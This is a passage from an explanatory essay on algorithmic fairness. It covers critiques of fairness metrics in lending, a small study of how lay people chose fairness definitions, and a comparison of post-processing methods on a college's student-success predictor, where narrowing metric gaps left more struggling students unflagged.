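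The 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* argues for judging policies by their consequences. In its college admissions example, several fairness criteria lead to a class that is less diverse and less academically prepared than the college could otherwise have had. The example uses causal versions of the criteria because admission itself affects whether a student graduates, so the result is not direct evidence about separation in lending. The paper says the spirit of its critique also applies to approximate limits, so relaxing the criteria slightly does not answer it.

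The single cut-off is only as fair as the risk estimates behind it. In the example, 24 of the 80 people refused in group B would have repaid, but the lender could not identify them. If that is because its records for group B are worse, better data would let it approve more of them. Separation has an advantage here because it penalises a model that predicts well only for the majority.

The lender could therefore treat an error-rate gap as a warning to examine its data, even if it never forces the gap to zero. Corbett-Davies and Goel are sceptical of this use too. They call such gaps poor measures for detecting discrimination, because a gap can also reflect real differences in risk.

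Their emphasis on consequences also helps when reading the invented grid. The adversary closes the true positive gap by approving 45 of group A's 60 repayers instead of 50. It still approves 30 of group B's 40 repayers, so creditworthy people in that group gain nothing. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) mentions the alternative of judging a system by how well the worst-off group fares, which would reveal this. Reweighted data does slightly better by that standard, because it approves 31 of group B's 40 repayers.

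### What people without AI expertise chose

*I think this is fair* asked 30 people without AI expertise who might be affected by credit decisions to define fairness themselves. It analysed the choices of 26 of them. The other four cared about which information the model should use, not about whether its results were fair.

Each participant selected attributes to protect, chose a metric for each, and set a limit on unfairness. They selected about six attributes on average, and 15 of the 26 participants included whether an applicant had given a telephone number. Twenty used different metrics for different attributes, and nobody chose independence. Their limits were often strict. For equalized odds between foreign workers and others, for example, the average was 3.2%.

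The sample was small and unusual, with 19 of the 30 recruits in their twenties and all but one holding a university degree. It is therefore weak evidence about which metrics the public prefers, but it does show that using one metric for every attribute may not reflect what people want. To respect such choices, a lender would need results for each combination of attribute and metric, and a method that meets every limit. To verify a limit of 3.2%, the lender would also need data on far more than the 200 applicants in the study's test set.

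The study's version of counterfactual fairness, the most popular metric, checks whether a decision changes when one attribute changes and everything else stays the same. A lender could therefore satisfy it by deleting the attribute, even if other features still revealed the applicant's group. People who help others choose a metric should explain what a lender could do without violating it.

### Smaller gaps and more missed students

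McConvey and colleagues show how an improvement in a metric can leave people worse off. Their college buys software that predicts which new students will complete their programmes, so that advisers can contact those at risk. The college cannot change the vendor's model. The researchers therefore built a similar model from the college's records, left it unchanged, and applied six post-processors to its predictions. The table shows how many of the 42,138 test predictions each method changed when it adjusted for one attribute at a time.

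| Method | What it does | Age | Gender | Residency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GetFair | Tunes one cut-off for everyone | 1,189 | 942 | 942 |
| Decoupled classifiers | Refits the scores for each group | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject option classification | Changes uncertain predictions | 1,693 | 1,688 | 1,141 |
| Modification with bias scores | Reverses predictions with high estimated bias | 0 | 4,842 | 76 |
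| Bias mitigation post-processing | Corrects predictions that seem to depend on the group | 86 | 0 | 706 |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Moves every group towards the same selection rate | 14,326 | 14,329 | 15,485 |

Three methods changed no decisions for at least one attribute, so a college that used one of them to improve fairness on that attribute would have gained nothing. Counting the changed decisions is an easy way to find this out.

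Modification with bias scores had the opposite problem. A positive prediction here means the student is expected to succeed, so a false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser contacts. When the method adjusted for gender, the gap in true positive rates between women and men shrank from 3.5 points to 0.3, and the gap in false positive rates from 15.5 to 10.3, so the model became fairer by both measures of separation. But the share of struggling students it missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. Judging by the published rates, about 3,400 of the 4,842 changed predictions took a struggling student off the advisers' list. McConvey and colleagues call this kind of result "fairness theatre".

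Group-balanced conformal prediction changed about a third of all predictions. With residency as the attribute, it cut the selection gap between domestic and international students from 16 points to 3.4, but the gap in true positive rates rose from 6 points to 13. It also flagged about 54% of students, up from 18%, though advisers can handle at most about 25%. Much of this happened because the researchers set a 50% target for predicted success. A target near the original rate would have been a fairer test. The method missed far fewer struggling students, so a college with enough advisers might still want to use it.

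Two other methods, reject option classification and bias mitigation post-processing, widened the residency gap because, as the researchers implemented them, they treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. For residency, that group was international students, whom the model already predicted would succeed more often than domestic students. Bias mitigation post-processing made all 706 of its changes in this group, and the share of struggling international students who were missed rose from 56% to 77%.

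These results come from one college and a replica of its model, and the researchers had to adapt some of the methods, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. The error about who needed help could still arise anywhere. Both methods treated a prediction of success as the favourable outcome, but a struggling student who is predicted to succeed gets no help. If the college had started by naming that harm, it would have compared the shares of struggling students the model missed, which were 44% for domestic students and 56% for international students. It would then have looked for a method that put more struggling international students on the advisers' list.
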